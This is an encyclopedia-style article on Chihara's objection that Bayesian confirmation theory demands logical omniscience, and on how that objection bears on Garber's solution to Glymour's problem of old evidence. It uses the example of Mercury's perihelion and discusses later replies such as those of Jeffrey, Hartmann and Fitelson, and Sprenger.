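# Chihara's logical omniscience objection to Bayesian confirmation theory

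## Old evidence and the demand to know all logical truths

Bayesian confirmation theory is an account of how evidence supports scientific hypotheses. It represents a scientist's opinions as degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and treats a fact as evidence for a hypothesis when learning the fact would make the scientist more confident in the hypothesis. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that facts scientists already know often support a new hypothesis, though the theory seems to imply that they cannot. This is now called the problem of old evidence. Several philosophers proposed solutions, including an influential one by Daniel Garber. In 1987 Charles Chihara argued in "Some Problems for Bayesian Confirmation Theory" that the theory also requires its ideal scientist to know every truth of logic, and that this requirement undercuts these solutions.

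### Confirmation as a rise in probability

Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, gives the rules of probability in their standard form. No statement has a probability below 0. Every logical truth has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Degrees of belief are coherent when they obey these axioms. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is then

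P(H | E) = P(H & E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

Under the rule of conditionalization, an agent who learns E replaces her old probability for H with her old probability for H given E. On the accompanying definition of confirmation, E confirms H when P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

The definition handles ordinary predictions well. If H logically implies E, then "H and E" is equivalent to H, and the formula reduces to P(H) / P(E). A physicist who gives H a probability of 0.2 and E a probability of 0.5 raises H to 0.4 when she learns E. Had she given E only 0.25, she would have raised H to 0.8. Surprising predictions therefore support a hypothesis more when they come true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses this to explain why the 1919 eclipse observations, which showed the Sun bending starlight, supported Einstein's general theory of relativity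 so strongly.

### Glymour's problem

Scientists also argue from facts that were common knowledge before anyone thought of the theory. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, Glymour (1980) mentions Copernicus, who relied on observations made over millennia, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already established. His third example, now the standard one, is the perihelion of Mercury, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, which shifts forward a little with each revolution. In Newtonian theory, the pull of the other planets explains more than 500 seconds of arc of this shift per century, but leaves about 45 seconds, give or take 5, unexplained (Janssen and Renn, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, 2021). Astronomers had known of this anomaly for more than half a century when Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences, on 18 November 1915, that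 his new theory accounted for 43 of the missing seconds.

Let E be the statement of Mercury's anomalous motion and H general relativity. In 1915 Einstein already knew E, so P(E) = 1 and the probability that E is false is 0. None of H's probability can then lie in cases where E is false, which means that P(H & E) = P(H). Hence

P(H | E) = P(H & E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

Conditionalizing on E does not change the probability of H, so by the definition E does not confirm H. The derivation does not depend on the content of H, so E cannot confirm any hypothesis, however well that hypothesis explains E.

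Physicists thought otherwise. Fleisher cites historical surveys from the philosopher John Earman, which suggest that scientists considered Mercury's perihelion motion the most important factor in confirming general relativity. Einstein's own view is a little less clear. He told a colleague years later that the result had given him heart palpitations, but Janssen and Renn also quote a 1952 letter in which he called the gravitational equations convincing even without the perihelion motion. His letters from November 1915 are jubilant, and they are better evidence of how he felt at the time.

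It is reasonable to say that nobody should be completely certain of an astronomical measurement, but this hardly helps. If P(E) is 0.999, P(H) is 0.3, and H implies E, then learning E for certain would raise the probability of H from 0.3 to about 0.3003. E now confirms H, but by an amount unrelated to how strong physicists found the argument. Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, notes the perverse general pattern that the more confident one becomes of the evidence, the less it can support anything. The problem is not limited to measuring support by the difference between P(H | E) and P(H). One alternative compares the probability of E if H is true with its probability if H is false. With the same numbers, those probabilities are 1 and about 0.9986, which is again almost no difference.

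A related objection is that general relativity does not imply the exact measured figure. Glymour answers that, given the known conditions, the theory implies that the figure lies within a certain interval, which is what astronomers believed anyway.

Some Bayesians still deny that there is any problem. An appendix to *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) attributes it to a misunderstanding of how Bayesian analysis works, and maintains that a proper analysis gives Mercury's motion considerable weight as evidence for general relativity. That result requires the probability of the motion, given that general relativity is false, to be well below 1. But a physicist who is already certain of the motion has no such actual degree of belief. The calculation may be the right one, but it still leaves Glymour's question of whose probabilities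 it uses.

### Rising belief and lasting support

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), distinguished two problems in Glymour's argument. What he calls the historical problem is that Bayesian theory needs to explain how Einstein could reasonably become more confident in general relativity in November 1915 without making a new observation. The ahistorical problem concerns a physicist today who learned about Mercury's orbit and general relativity years ago. Being reminded of the orbit no longer changes her confidence in general relativity. The orbit is still good evidence for it, but the Bayesian definition of confirmation does not explain why.

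For the ahistorical problem, Garber was content with some version of the counterfactual solution, which judges E's support for H by the probabilities the agent would have if she did not know E. Glymour had already raised doubts about this solution. After three coin tosses, it is easy to recover the probability the outcome had beforehand, but there is no such clear starting point for Mercury's anomaly. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb obtained a substantially higher value around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the anomaly remained a possible mathematical mistake until Eric Doolittle confirmed it by a different method in 1912. Belief in the anomaly grew over decades, and it is unclear which point in that period should supply the earlier probability. Colin Howson's *The 'old evidence'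 problem* (1991) nonetheless defended a counterfactual solution against Chihara's criticisms.

Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, appealed instead to what actually happened, proposing that E counts as part of someone's evidence for H if E raised that person's probability for H at some time in the past. The drawback is that the order of discovery then matters. In Eells's own example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, and would have a probability of 0.7 given E alone, 0.9 given F alone, and 0.8 given both. If someone learns E first, E is evidence for the hypothesis, because it raised her probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If she learns F first, E is evidence against it, because it lowered her probability from 0.9 to 0.8. She ends up knowing the same things with the same confidence in either case. Eells was willing to accept this, though he also sketched a variant that ignores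 the order.

Christensen describes a man who wonders whether deer live in a wood. The man finds droppings, becomes nearly certain that deer live there, and then finds a shed antler. The antler barely raises his confidence because he is already convinced, yet it seems to be as good evidence of deer as the droppings. The example is persuasive, and it suggests that the lasting support evidence gives a belief cannot simply consist in how much it once changed someone's confidence.

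Neither proposal addresses the historical problem. As Garber observes, Einstein's confidence actually rose while he knew about Mercury's anomaly, not in an imagined situation in which he had never heard of it. Christensen argues that an agent with unlimited powers of reasoning would never face the historical problem, since she would see at once how each hypothesis bears on what she knows. She would still face the ahistorical problem, because some of her firmly held beliefs would still support others. An appeal to ignorance of logic can therefore solve at most the historical problem.

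### How the axioms produce logical omniscience

Logical omniscience means giving probability 1 to every logical truth and respecting every entailment, however hard either may be to discover. The axioms yield both parts in a few lines. The first is simply the second axiom. For the other, suppose that A entails B. Then B is true in exactly two kinds of case: those where A is true, and those where B is true without A. These exclude each other, so by the third axiom

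P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring identify these two results as the main sources of logical omniscience in orthodox Bayesianism. An agent may fail to see that A entails B because the proof runs to hundreds of pages, but she is still incoherent if she is more confident of A than of B.

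How strict the second axiom is depends on its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists versions that assign probability 1 only to the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. Even the weakest version covers formulas too long for anyone to check.

Garber thought the consequence absurd. Most people do not know the smallest prime number above one million or how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. The prime is 1,000,003. If mathematical truths count along with logical ones, as Garber takes them to, someone who gives that statement a probability of 0.8 is incoherent, while someone who gives 0.8 to the correct number of volumes breaks no rule. Yet not knowing the prime seems no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes.

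The traditional reason for accepting axioms with this consequence is the Dutch book argument, which derives them from betting. An agent whose degree of belief in a statement is 0.75 regards 75p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and is equally willing to buy or sell at that price. In an example scaled down from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also gives 0.30 to the statement's negation. She will buy tickets on both, for £1.05 altogether. Exactly one will pay out, so she loses 5p whatever happens. Agents whose degrees of belief violate the axioms are open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own degrees of belief but together guarantee a loss.

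The Dutch book argument also requires logical omniscience, as a single bet shows. Suppose an agent has not recognised that T is a theorem and believes it to degree 0.90. A bettor offers her 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if T is true. She considers the price fair and sells. But T is true in every possible state of the world, so she must pay out £1 and loses 10p. Mahtani describes the general case in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, where an agent whose degree of belief in a tautology is less than 1 receives that amount in pounds and inevitably pays back £1.

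The bettor needs only logic to arrange this, not inside information about horses or planets. The agent who paid £1.05 in the earlier example could have found her mistake by adding two numbers, but to find her mistake about T she may need a proof that nobody has yet discovered.

Glymour observed that an agent can protect herself by declining bets, and concluded that the argument does not show that degrees of belief must be probabilities. William Talbott, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on Bayesian epistemology, reports Frank Ramsey's reading of the argument, which does not depend on anyone actually betting. On this reading, the agent's fault is that she values the same bet differently under different descriptions. For example, a ticket on T pays in exactly the same circumstances as a ticket on "it is raining or it is not", but she prices the first at 90p and the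 second at £1. Pricing them differently does not seem irrational if she has no way of telling that they are equivalent. Still, Talbott concludes that, by Ramsey's standard, it is irrational not to recognise all the logical consequences of one's beliefs.

Much also depends on what "guaranteed" means, and Mahtani shows that it can be read in several ways. On the usual reading, a loss is guaranteed if it occurs in every possible world, and a theorem such as T is true in all of them. If the possibilities also included logically impossible situations that the agent cannot rule out, T would be false in some of them. Selling the ticket for 90p would then look like an ordinary bet that went badly.

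### What Einstein learned in 1915

The history of the Mercury calculation shows how far a great physicist can be from logical omniscience. In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what an earlier version of the theory, the *Entwurf* (German for "outline"), implied for Mercury's motion. Einstein wrote down 1821 seconds of arc per century, more than three times the planet's entire observed motion, and noted beside it that the result had been "independently checked". Janssen and Renn explain that the two had used a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large, and that the formula squares this mass. The correct figure for that theory was 18 seconds, far short of what was needed, but Einstein continued to work on the theory.

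Calculation also helped to discredit the *Entwurf*. In 1913 Einstein checked whether its equations held in a rotating frame of reference and, because of several mistakes, concluded that they did, as he had hoped. According to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022), he repeated the calculation in the autumn of 1915, found that they did not, and connected the failure with the theory's poor result for Mercury. He lost confidence in the *Entwurf* and within weeks became much more confident in another theory, without a new observation in either case.

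In November 1915, Einstein learned that general relativity yields the known motion of Mercury. Let H ⊢ E mean that hypothesis H logically implies evidence E, given the auxiliary facts about the Sun and the orbit. Glymour discussed the idea that discovering H ⊢ E, rather than E, raises the probability of H. He thought the idea correct "in a sense", though he doubted that bare implication was the connection that mattered. Garber based his solution to the problem of old evidence on this idea.

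The obstacle is coherence. If H implies E, then H ⊢ E is a logical truth, and a coherent agent gives it probability 1. The derivation that made E useless now applies to H ⊢ E as well:

P(H | H ⊢ E) = P(H).

Garber grants that old evidence sometimes adds nothing, as when a scientist builds a hypothesis specifically to account for E and knows from the start that it will. A logically omniscient agent is always in that position, because she never considers a hypothesis without already knowing which of her observations it entails. Bayesians had long tolerated logical omniscience as a harmless idealisation, and Talbott reports that most still keep it, since giving it up threatens almost all the important results of the theory. Garber thought the Mercury case showed that it was not harmless, because Bayesians lack a full account of how people learn from experience if they have no account of how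 people learn logical truths.

Garber therefore proposed to let H ⊢ E have a probability below 1, and Chihara objects to that step. If Einstein had been coherent by the ordinary standard, he would have been certain as soon as he wrote down his field equations that they accounted for the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion, and he would have learned nothing from the calculation he presented to the Academy.

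## Garber's solution and Chihara's objection to it

Garber wanted scientists to conditionalize on the entailments they discover, just as they would on newly observed facts. He therefore had to explain how a scientist could be coherent and still be unsure whether H ⊢ E before discovering it.

Garber first considered another approach, suggested by the statistician I. J. Good. On this approach, someone who learns that H implies E sets P(E | H) to 1 and then adjusts her other beliefs until they are coherent again. Garber objects that this leaves P(H) open, since she can restore coherence by raising it, lowering it or leaving it alone. The approach is also useless for old evidence, because if E is already certain, P(E | H) is already 1 and she has nothing to adjust.

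### Local and global Bayesianism

Garber defines coherence as immunity to a Dutch book, so how much logic an agent must know depends on which states of the world count as possible.

Garber describes global Bayesians as wanting to build a "scientific robot" that takes in all the evidence and returns a degree of belief in every hypothesis. The robot needs a single ideal language for the whole of science, logic and mathematics. The possible states of the world are the complete and consistent descriptions of it in that language. Every logical truth holds in all of these descriptions, so the robot must be certain of it.

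Garber doubts that any one language could express everything science will ever need, and he points out that scientists do not reason in such a language anyway. He prefers a local Bayesianism, which he compares to a hand-held calculator. The scientist enters only the statements that matter to her problem, along with her opinions about them. She enters each hypothesis as a single unit, without its internal structure. She uses her understanding of a hypothesis to choose its starting probability, but not in the calculation itself. He says most practising Bayesian statisticians already work this way.

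He then treats H ⊢ E in the same way. He starts with a language L, which contains simple statements and everything one can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". For every A and B in L, he adds A ⊢ B as a new simple statement, and calls the enlarged language L*. The possible states are all the ways of marking the simple statements true or false. In some of these states H ⊢ E is false, even if H entails E.

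Suppose that H entails E, and that an agent who believes H ⊢ E to degree 0.3 sells, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if H ⊢ E is true. She loses 70p in every logically possible world. But in some of Garber's states the ticket pays nothing and she keeps the 30p, so she is coherent by his definition.

So far nothing makes "⊢" mean "implies". Garber therefore adds a condition:

P(A & B & A ⊢ B) = P(A & A ⊢ B).

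This assigns probability 0 to cases in which A is true, A implies B, and B is false. An agent who is certain of both A and A ⊢ B must then be certain of B, as in modus ponens. A hypothesis known to imply two contradictory statements must also have probability 0. Other familiar features of implication do not follow. For example, an agent may be more confident that A implies B and B implies C than that A implies C. Garber was willing to add further conditions, but warned that each would leave the agent less freedom and bring her closer to logical omniscience.

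### What Garber proved

Garber first proved that his condition does not bring back logical omniscience. Some probability functions satisfy it and still give every statement of the form A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

Garber's main theorem concerns old evidence, so it assumes that E is certain. It also assumes that, by the logic of L, E is not a contradiction, H does not rule E out, and E does not entail H. Then, for any values of P(H) and P(H ⊢ E) strictly between 0 and 1, infinitely many probability functions satisfy the condition and make P(H | H ⊢ E) greater than P(H). In his example, H and H ⊢ E each have probability 0.4, and the probability that both are true is 0.3. Learning H ⊢ E raises the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

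A slightly fuller model also allows for results that count against a theory. A physicist is certain of E, Mercury's anomalous motion, and has a new theory H, but has not yet worked out what H implies about Mercury. She thinks the calculation could end in three ways.

| Result of the calculation | Its probability | Probability of H given this result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H ⊢ E | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
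| H ⊢ not-E | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The 0 in the second row follows from Garber's condition, because a theory that implies something false is itself false. Her present probability for H is the sum of the last column, 0.20. When she calculates that H implies E and conditionalizes on this, the probability of H doubles to 0.4, although she has made no new observation. Some of the increase comes merely from ruling out that E refutes H. If she had learned only that H does not imply not-E, its probability would have risen to 0.20 / 0.7, or about 0.29.

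Now suppose that H does entail E, and that she must be coherent by the ordinary standard. Then H ⊢ E has probability 1 before she does the calculation, and the other two results have probability 0. If she still gives H a probability of 0.4 given H ⊢ E, her initial probability for H is already 0.4, and the calculation cannot change it.

Even on Garber's standard, the increase depends on the probabilities she starts with. If the 0.4 in the first row were 0.1, the probability of H would start at 0.11 and fall to 0.10 when she learned that H implies E, and her beliefs would be just as coherent. Garber acknowledges that his construction allows this. Learning H ⊢ E raises the probability of H only if the agent thinks H ⊢ E is more likely if H is true than if H is false. In the original model those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.225. But someone with an arbitrary hypothesis in biology would have no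 reason to think it more likely to imply Kepler's laws if it is true. Garber reports that he could not find any illuminating description of the cases in which the first probability ought to be higher.

Garber proved that discovering an implication can raise confidence in a theory, but Eells objects that he gives no argument that it should. Richard Jeffrey soon supplied a theorem meant to show this. Garber left the matter to historians, who would have to establish that the scientists were at first unsure of the implication, had suitable prior opinions, and became more confident because they discovered it. He adds that Glymour, in the discussion after a talk on the paper, thought the Einstein case met these conditions.

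### Chihara's argument

Chihara objects that a Bayesian is not entitled to the 0.3 in the first row. The numbered steps below are a reconstruction, not his wording. Later replies attribute to him the charge that Bayesian theory presupposes logical omniscience, and the remaining steps apply that charge to Garber's model.

1. A rational scientist's degrees of belief are coherent.
2. Coherent degrees of belief give probability 1 to every logical truth.
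3. If H entails E, then H ⊢ E is a logical truth.
4. So a rational scientist who considers H already gives H ⊢ E probability 1.
5. Conditionalizing on a statement that already has probability 1 changes nothing.
6. So learning H ⊢ E cannot raise her probability for H.
7. A Garber-style solution needs H ⊢ E to raise it, so no such solution is open to a Bayesian who accepts steps 1 and 2.

The argument applies equally to Jeffrey's version and to a similar proposal that Ilkka Niiniluoto published in the same year as Garber's. It does not apply to the counterfactual solution, because an agent who knows all of logic but has never heard of Mercury's anomaly can still learn about it and become more confident in general relativity.

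Chihara had a different objection to the counterfactual solution. Christensen cites his 1987 paper, along with Glymour, for the doubt that imagining someone ignorant of E determines her other probabilities. If both objections succeed, Bayesians lose Garber's explanation of why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915 and the usual explanation of why Mercury's orbit still supports the theory today.

### Does a sure loss show that the physicist is irrational?

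Chihara had already criticised the usual argument for step 1 in "The Dutch Book Argument: Its Logical Flaws, Its Subjective Sources" (1979), written with Ralph Kennedy. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, credit Kennedy, Chihara and several others with the point, which Glymour also made, that an agent can decline the bets. She needs only deductive logic to see that a package of bets is bound to lose, whatever her degrees of belief.

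Bacchus and colleagues argue that a defender of the Dutch book argument needs several more assumptions. Someone must force the agent to post odds on everything and take all bets at those odds. The odds must match her real degrees of belief, and she must have reason to guard against a clever opponent trying to exploit her. They also describe a perfectly cold-blooded bettor who has a good reason to break the probability axioms. A ticket on S and a ticket on not-S will together return exactly £1, but only once the matter is settled. Her money is tied up until then, so she will pay less than £1 for the pair. If her prices measure her degrees of belief, her degrees of belief in S and not-S add up to less than 1.

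Refusing bets is less help to the physicist who sells the ticket on H ⊢ E for 30p, since only the calculation she has not yet done would reveal the loss. But it is hard to blame her for selling. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, observes that losing a bet against a necessary truth could not show that he was irrational if he could not have known that it was necessary. An agent can therefore decline the bets if she can see her mistake, and is not unreasonable to accept them if she cannot. Neither case gives much reason to think that Einstein should have been certain of the result before he calculated it.

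Chihara therefore could not easily accuse Garber's physicist of irrationality, at least on the basis of Dutch books, but his objection does not require that accusation. It targets people who already hold that rational belief is coherent, and it derives an unwelcome consequence from that standard. They can avoid the consequence by giving up the Dutch book argument, but then they need another reason to accept the probability axioms, including the ones that took the physicist from 0.2 to 0.4. Garber in particular defines coherence in terms of bets, and describes it as the only necessary condition on beliefs at a given time that Bayesians can agree on.

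### May the agent ignore what H ⊢ E means?

Garber's defence depends on what "logical truth" means. If it means anything true in virtue of its meaning, he rejects step 2, because coherence over L* requires certainty only about the tautologies of L*. If it means only those tautologies, he rejects step 3, because H ⊢ E is a simple statement in L* and no simple statement is a tautology. Chihara's argument succeeds only if there is some reason why the agent's probabilities must reflect the full meaning of H ⊢ E.

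In Garber's defense, Bayesians often ignore meaning, and nobody objects when a statistician represents a complicated hypothesis with a single letter. However, the physicist cannot completely ignore the meaning of H ⊢ E. She gives H a probability of 0 in the second row, and finds the result in the first row encouraging, because she reads "⊢" as "implies". Garber's condition includes enough of this meaning to make the model work but leaves out whatever would bring back omniscience, and he needs an independent reason for including only that much.

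Eells argues that Garber has none. The statement "for all x, if x is F then x is F" is obvious to anyone who understands it, but it depends on the word "all", which L* does not analyse. It therefore enters L* as a simple statement, and Garber's agent may give it a probability of 0.5. L* also contains arbitrarily long tautologies, and she must be certain of every one. Garber thus demands too little logical knowledge in some cases and too much in others. Building L* on a richer logic would not help, because it would still leave out some obvious truths and include some hopelessly complicated ones. Eells credits these points to Martin Barrett, a member of his seminar.

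Eells also compares two entailments of the same form. Let A and B be long compounds in L*, where A entails B because of how its "and"s, "or"s and "not"s are arranged. The agent must be certain that if A is true then B is. Let H and E have the same structure as A and B when written out in full, but suppose the agent has entered each in L* as a single unit. She is then allowed to doubt H ⊢ E. But if she is good enough at logic to see the connection between A and B, it is a mystery how she could miss the same connection between H and E. An agent who met Garber's standard would rarely be as unsure of such an implication as the physicist in the model.

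Garber does address a related puzzle. When A entails B by the logic of L, his agent must be certain of "if A then B" but may doubt A ⊢ B. Garber replies that one can be sure the compound "if A then B" is true without being sure it is logically valid, which is what A ⊢ B means. He offers an optional rule that would require certainty of both. He thinks he would lose little by adopting it, because the implications that interest scientists usually depend on "all" and "some", which L does not analyse.

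He might also answer Eells that a real problem involves only a handful of simple statements, so a small truth table would show whether any compound of them is a tautology. This is a fair point about practice and makes the excessive demand look less serious, but it doesn't address the agent who doubts that every F is F.

Eells would keep the general strategy but require a rational agent to recognise only the easy logical facts. Alternatively, rationality might come in degrees, depending on how much logic she recognised. He does not say how to measure difficulty, and without such a measure his proposal does not yet determine what probability an agent should give H ⊢ E.

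### Does "⊢" still mean "implies"?

Van Fraassen objects instead that Garber gives "⊢" too little meaning. He imagines a stubborn Bayesian who insists that whenever old evidence seems to raise a scientist's confidence, she must really have conditionalized on some new proposition. This Bayesian has no idea what the proposition is, but calls it "H ⊢ E" for convenience. Naming the proposition doesn't solve the problem, so Garber's solution is an improvement only if his "H ⊢ E" really means that H implies E.

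Modus ponens does not guarantee this. "A and B" also satisfies Garber's condition, since B is true whenever A is true and "A and B" is true. Garber had conceded this in a note. He had also suggested that "⊢" could stand for other relations, such as E's being a positive instance of H. But van Fraassen points out that some of these do not even satisfy modus ponens. His example is the gas law PV = rT. A gas with pressure 2, volume 4 and temperature 8/r is a positive instance of the law, but the law could be true without the gas having those values.

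The obvious rule to add is conditional proof, which lets you conclude that A implies B if you can derive B by assuming A. In van Fraassen's probabilistic version, P(A ⊢ B) should be 1 if B is certain given A, both now and in every state of opinion the agent could reach by learning more. But old evidence E is already certain, and conditionalizing never makes a certain statement uncertain. E will therefore be certain given H in every state the physicist can reach, so the new rule requires her P(H ⊢ E) to be 1 instead of 0.3 before she has calculated anything. Van Fraassen proves more generally that under the two rules A ⊢ B always has the same probability as "it is not the case that A is true and B is false", which is far weaker than implication.

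This result is surprising, and it is reasonable to suspect the rule. It would require a biologist who knew Kepler's laws to be certain that her hypothesis about cell division implied them. In ordinary logic, a derivation of E from H shows that H implies E only if it does not use E as an extra premise, and an agent who is already certain of E has in effect been given that premise. Garber had rejected a similar rule for similar reasons. Under that rule, an agent who was certain of "if A then B" would also be certain of A ⊢ B, and Garber saw that this would make P(H ⊢ E) equal to 1 for any known E.

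Van Fraassen sees that one could avoid the result by also considering states of opinion in which E is not certain. But these would be opinions the scientist might have held without the evidence, and he thinks it hopeless to say what they would have been. The counterfactual solution faces the same difficulty. His theorem does not refute Garber, who never accepted conditional proof in this form. But it does give Garber reason to say which further rules "⊢" obeys, and how an agent who is certain of E could follow them and remain unsure of H ⊢ E. Van Fraassen recalls that neither Garber nor Jeffrey seemed impressed when he first wrote up the criticism, and he put it aside for a time.

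He accepts that people become more confident in a hypothesis when they realise that it fits what they already knew. He thinks this happens because we express our opinions in sentences we only partly understand, and that the difficulty is not specific to scientific method.

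## Replies that repair Garber's model or do without it

Garber proved that discovering H ⊢ E can raise the probability of H, but he could not say when it should. Several philosophers have tried to supply those conditions. Colin Howson rejected this approach because he thought the support for H comes from E itself rather than from the discovery. He also denied that Bayesian theory requires anyone to know all of logic.

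### Jeffrey's conditions

Richard Jeffrey (1983), in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, took Newton's work on the tides as his example. He conjectured that Newton did not know the detailed facts about the tides when he formulated his theory of gravitation, but thought that the theory, if true, ought to imply them. Discovering that it did would then support the theory. Jeffrey contrasted this with a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. That discovery would count against the theory, because a theory of acupuncture that implies a fact about gravity probably implies everything, and is therefore inconsistent.

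Eells gives a simplified version of Jeffrey's main theorem, with four conditions:

1. E is certain, and H has a probability above 0.
2. H ⊢ E and H ⊢ not-E each have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent is certain that they are not both true.
3. Learning that H implies either E or not-E, without learning which, would not lower the probability of H.
4. Garber's modus ponens condition holds.

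It follows that P(H | H ⊢ E) is greater than P(H). To see why, suppose the agent learns in two stages. She first learns that H implies one of the two statements, and by condition 3 the probability of H does not fall. She then learns that the statement is E. This rules out the case in which H implies something false, where H had no probability anyway, so the probability of H rises by the factor

[P(H ⊢ E) + P(H ⊢ not-E)] / P(H ⊢ E).

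The physicist who gave a probability of 0.3 to each of H ⊢ E and H ⊢ not-E only just meets condition 3. The first stage leaves the probability of H at 0.20, and the second doubles it to 0.40.

Eells shows how restrictive condition 3 is. If H ⊢ E and H ⊢ not-E are equally likely, P(H | H ⊢ E) must be at least twice P(H). If other evidence has already raised P(H) to 0.6, P(H | H ⊢ E) would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible. Jeffrey's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a well-supported theory when the scientist has no idea whether H will turn out to entail E or not-E.

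Yet H ⊢ E can support such a theory. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.6, that H ⊢ E and H ⊢ not-E have probabilities of 0.1 each, and that learning H ⊢ E would raise the probability of H to 0.9. Learning only that H implies one of the two would lower it to 0.45, because H might imply the false one. Jeffrey's conditions are therefore sufficient for logical learning to support a theory, but not necessary.

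Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, also objects to the reasoning behind condition 3. Making definite predictions makes a theory a good one to work on, but not more likely to be true. If anything, a theory with more content can be wrong in more ways.

Eells doubts that any set of conditions will cover every case, since so much depends on what H and E are about and on what else the scientist believes. He quotes an earlier paper by Chihara, which describes prior probabilities as a sort of summary of varied information, hunches and even vague memories. The scientist's prior probabilities may be the simplest explanation of why H ⊢ E supports H. This concedes less than it seems to, because Bayesians have no general rule for when ordinary evidence supports a hypothesis either.

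### From entailment to explanation

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replace implication with explanation and bring in a rival theory. The scientist is unsure whether H adequately explains E, and whether H's best competitor does. They prove that learning that H explains E raises the probability of H, provided that four comparisons hold:

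- H is more probable if it alone explains E than if neither theory does.
- H is more probable if it alone explains E than if only the competitor does.
- H is more probable if both explain E than if only the competitor does.
- H is at least as probable if both explain E as if neither does.

In the proof, the comparisons together imply that H is at least as probable in each case where it explains E as in any case where it does not, and usually more probable.

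These conditions place no upper limit on the initial probability of H, so they avoid Eells's difficulty. But in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) found a gap in them, which the following numbers illustrate.

| What explains E | Probability of this case | Probability of H in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Both theories | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Only H | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |
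| Only the competitor | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All four comparisons hold, and the probability of H starts at 0.73. Learning that H explains E raises it to 0.85, as the theorem implies. But also learning that the competitor fails to explain E lowers it to 0.5, below where it began. A scientist with these opinions would lose confidence in general relativity on finding that nothing else explained Mercury's perihelion advance. Eva and Hartmann rule out such cases by requiring H to be equally probable whether both theories explain E or neither does.

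They then propose a simpler model of their own. Let A be the statement that H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. They assume only that H is more probable if A is true than if it is false. The scientist need not become certain of A. She updates by Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for evidence that changes the probability of a statement without making it certain:

new P(H) = P(H | A) × new P(A) + P(H | not-A) × new P(not-A).

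If H has a probability of 0.7 given A and 0.1 given not-A, raising the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8 raises that of H from 0.22 to 0.58. This captures a point that Garber's model omits, which is that showing that general relativity explained Mercury's motion would do little to support it if a large and varied class of incompatible theories explained it too. Eva and Hartmann acknowledge that the model assumes scientists have degrees of belief in statements like A, and that historians would have to check this case by case.

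Kinney (2019), in *Inductive Explanation and Garber-Style Solutions to the Problem of Old Evidence*, also objects to the move to explanation. Kinney accepts Garber's own solution for the sake of argument, but argues that the versions proposed by Sprenger and by Hartmann and Fitelson are unsound or poorly motivated when H makes E likely without implying it.

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that appealing to explanation does not avoid Chihara's objection, even though "H adequately explains E" does not look like a logical truth. Howson's reason is that a scientist's background information includes her standards for a good explanation. She could therefore work out by logic whether H meets those standards, so a coherent agent would already know the answer.

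This reply is convincing for Mercury, where the explanation consisted of a derivation, but it does not cover everything that could make A more probable. Urbain Le Verrier had proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. If astronomers searched for Vulcan without finding it, even a logically omniscient agent could become more confident that general relativity was the only available explanation. In November 1915, however, a calculation changed Einstein's mind. Eva and Hartmann, like Jeffrey and like Hartmann and Fitelson, still need an agent who is not logically omniscient to represent that change.

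### Sprenger's hypothetical scientist

Sprenger combines logical learning with the counterfactual solution. He uses the probabilities of a hypothetical scientist who understands the theoretical principles but reasons imperfectly and does not know the full record of observations. This scientist is unsure of both E and H ⊢ E, and her probabilities must meet three conditions.

The first condition is that E is certain if H is true and H implies E. The second is that if H is false, E is equally likely whether or not H implies it. To motivate the second condition, Sprenger imagines that Steven has had to cancel a ski trip and mentions that he would have bought a winter jacket if he had gone. We learn nothing from this about whether he will buy one now. The third condition is that E must not be too likely if H is true but does not imply E. The exact limit on this probability is the odds of H ⊢ E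 if H is true, divided by the odds of H ⊢ E if H is false.

For example, suppose the scientist gives H a probability of 0.2, and H ⊢ E a probability of 0.4 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false. The limit is then about 0.67. She gives E a probability of 0.3 if H is true but doesn't imply E, which is well below the limit, and 0.1 if H is false. Learning E raises the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.59, and then learning H ⊢ E raises it to 0.67. The discovery that H implies E supports H here only because E is true. If she had learned H ⊢ E without E, the probability of H would have fallen slightly, from 0.2 to 0.17.

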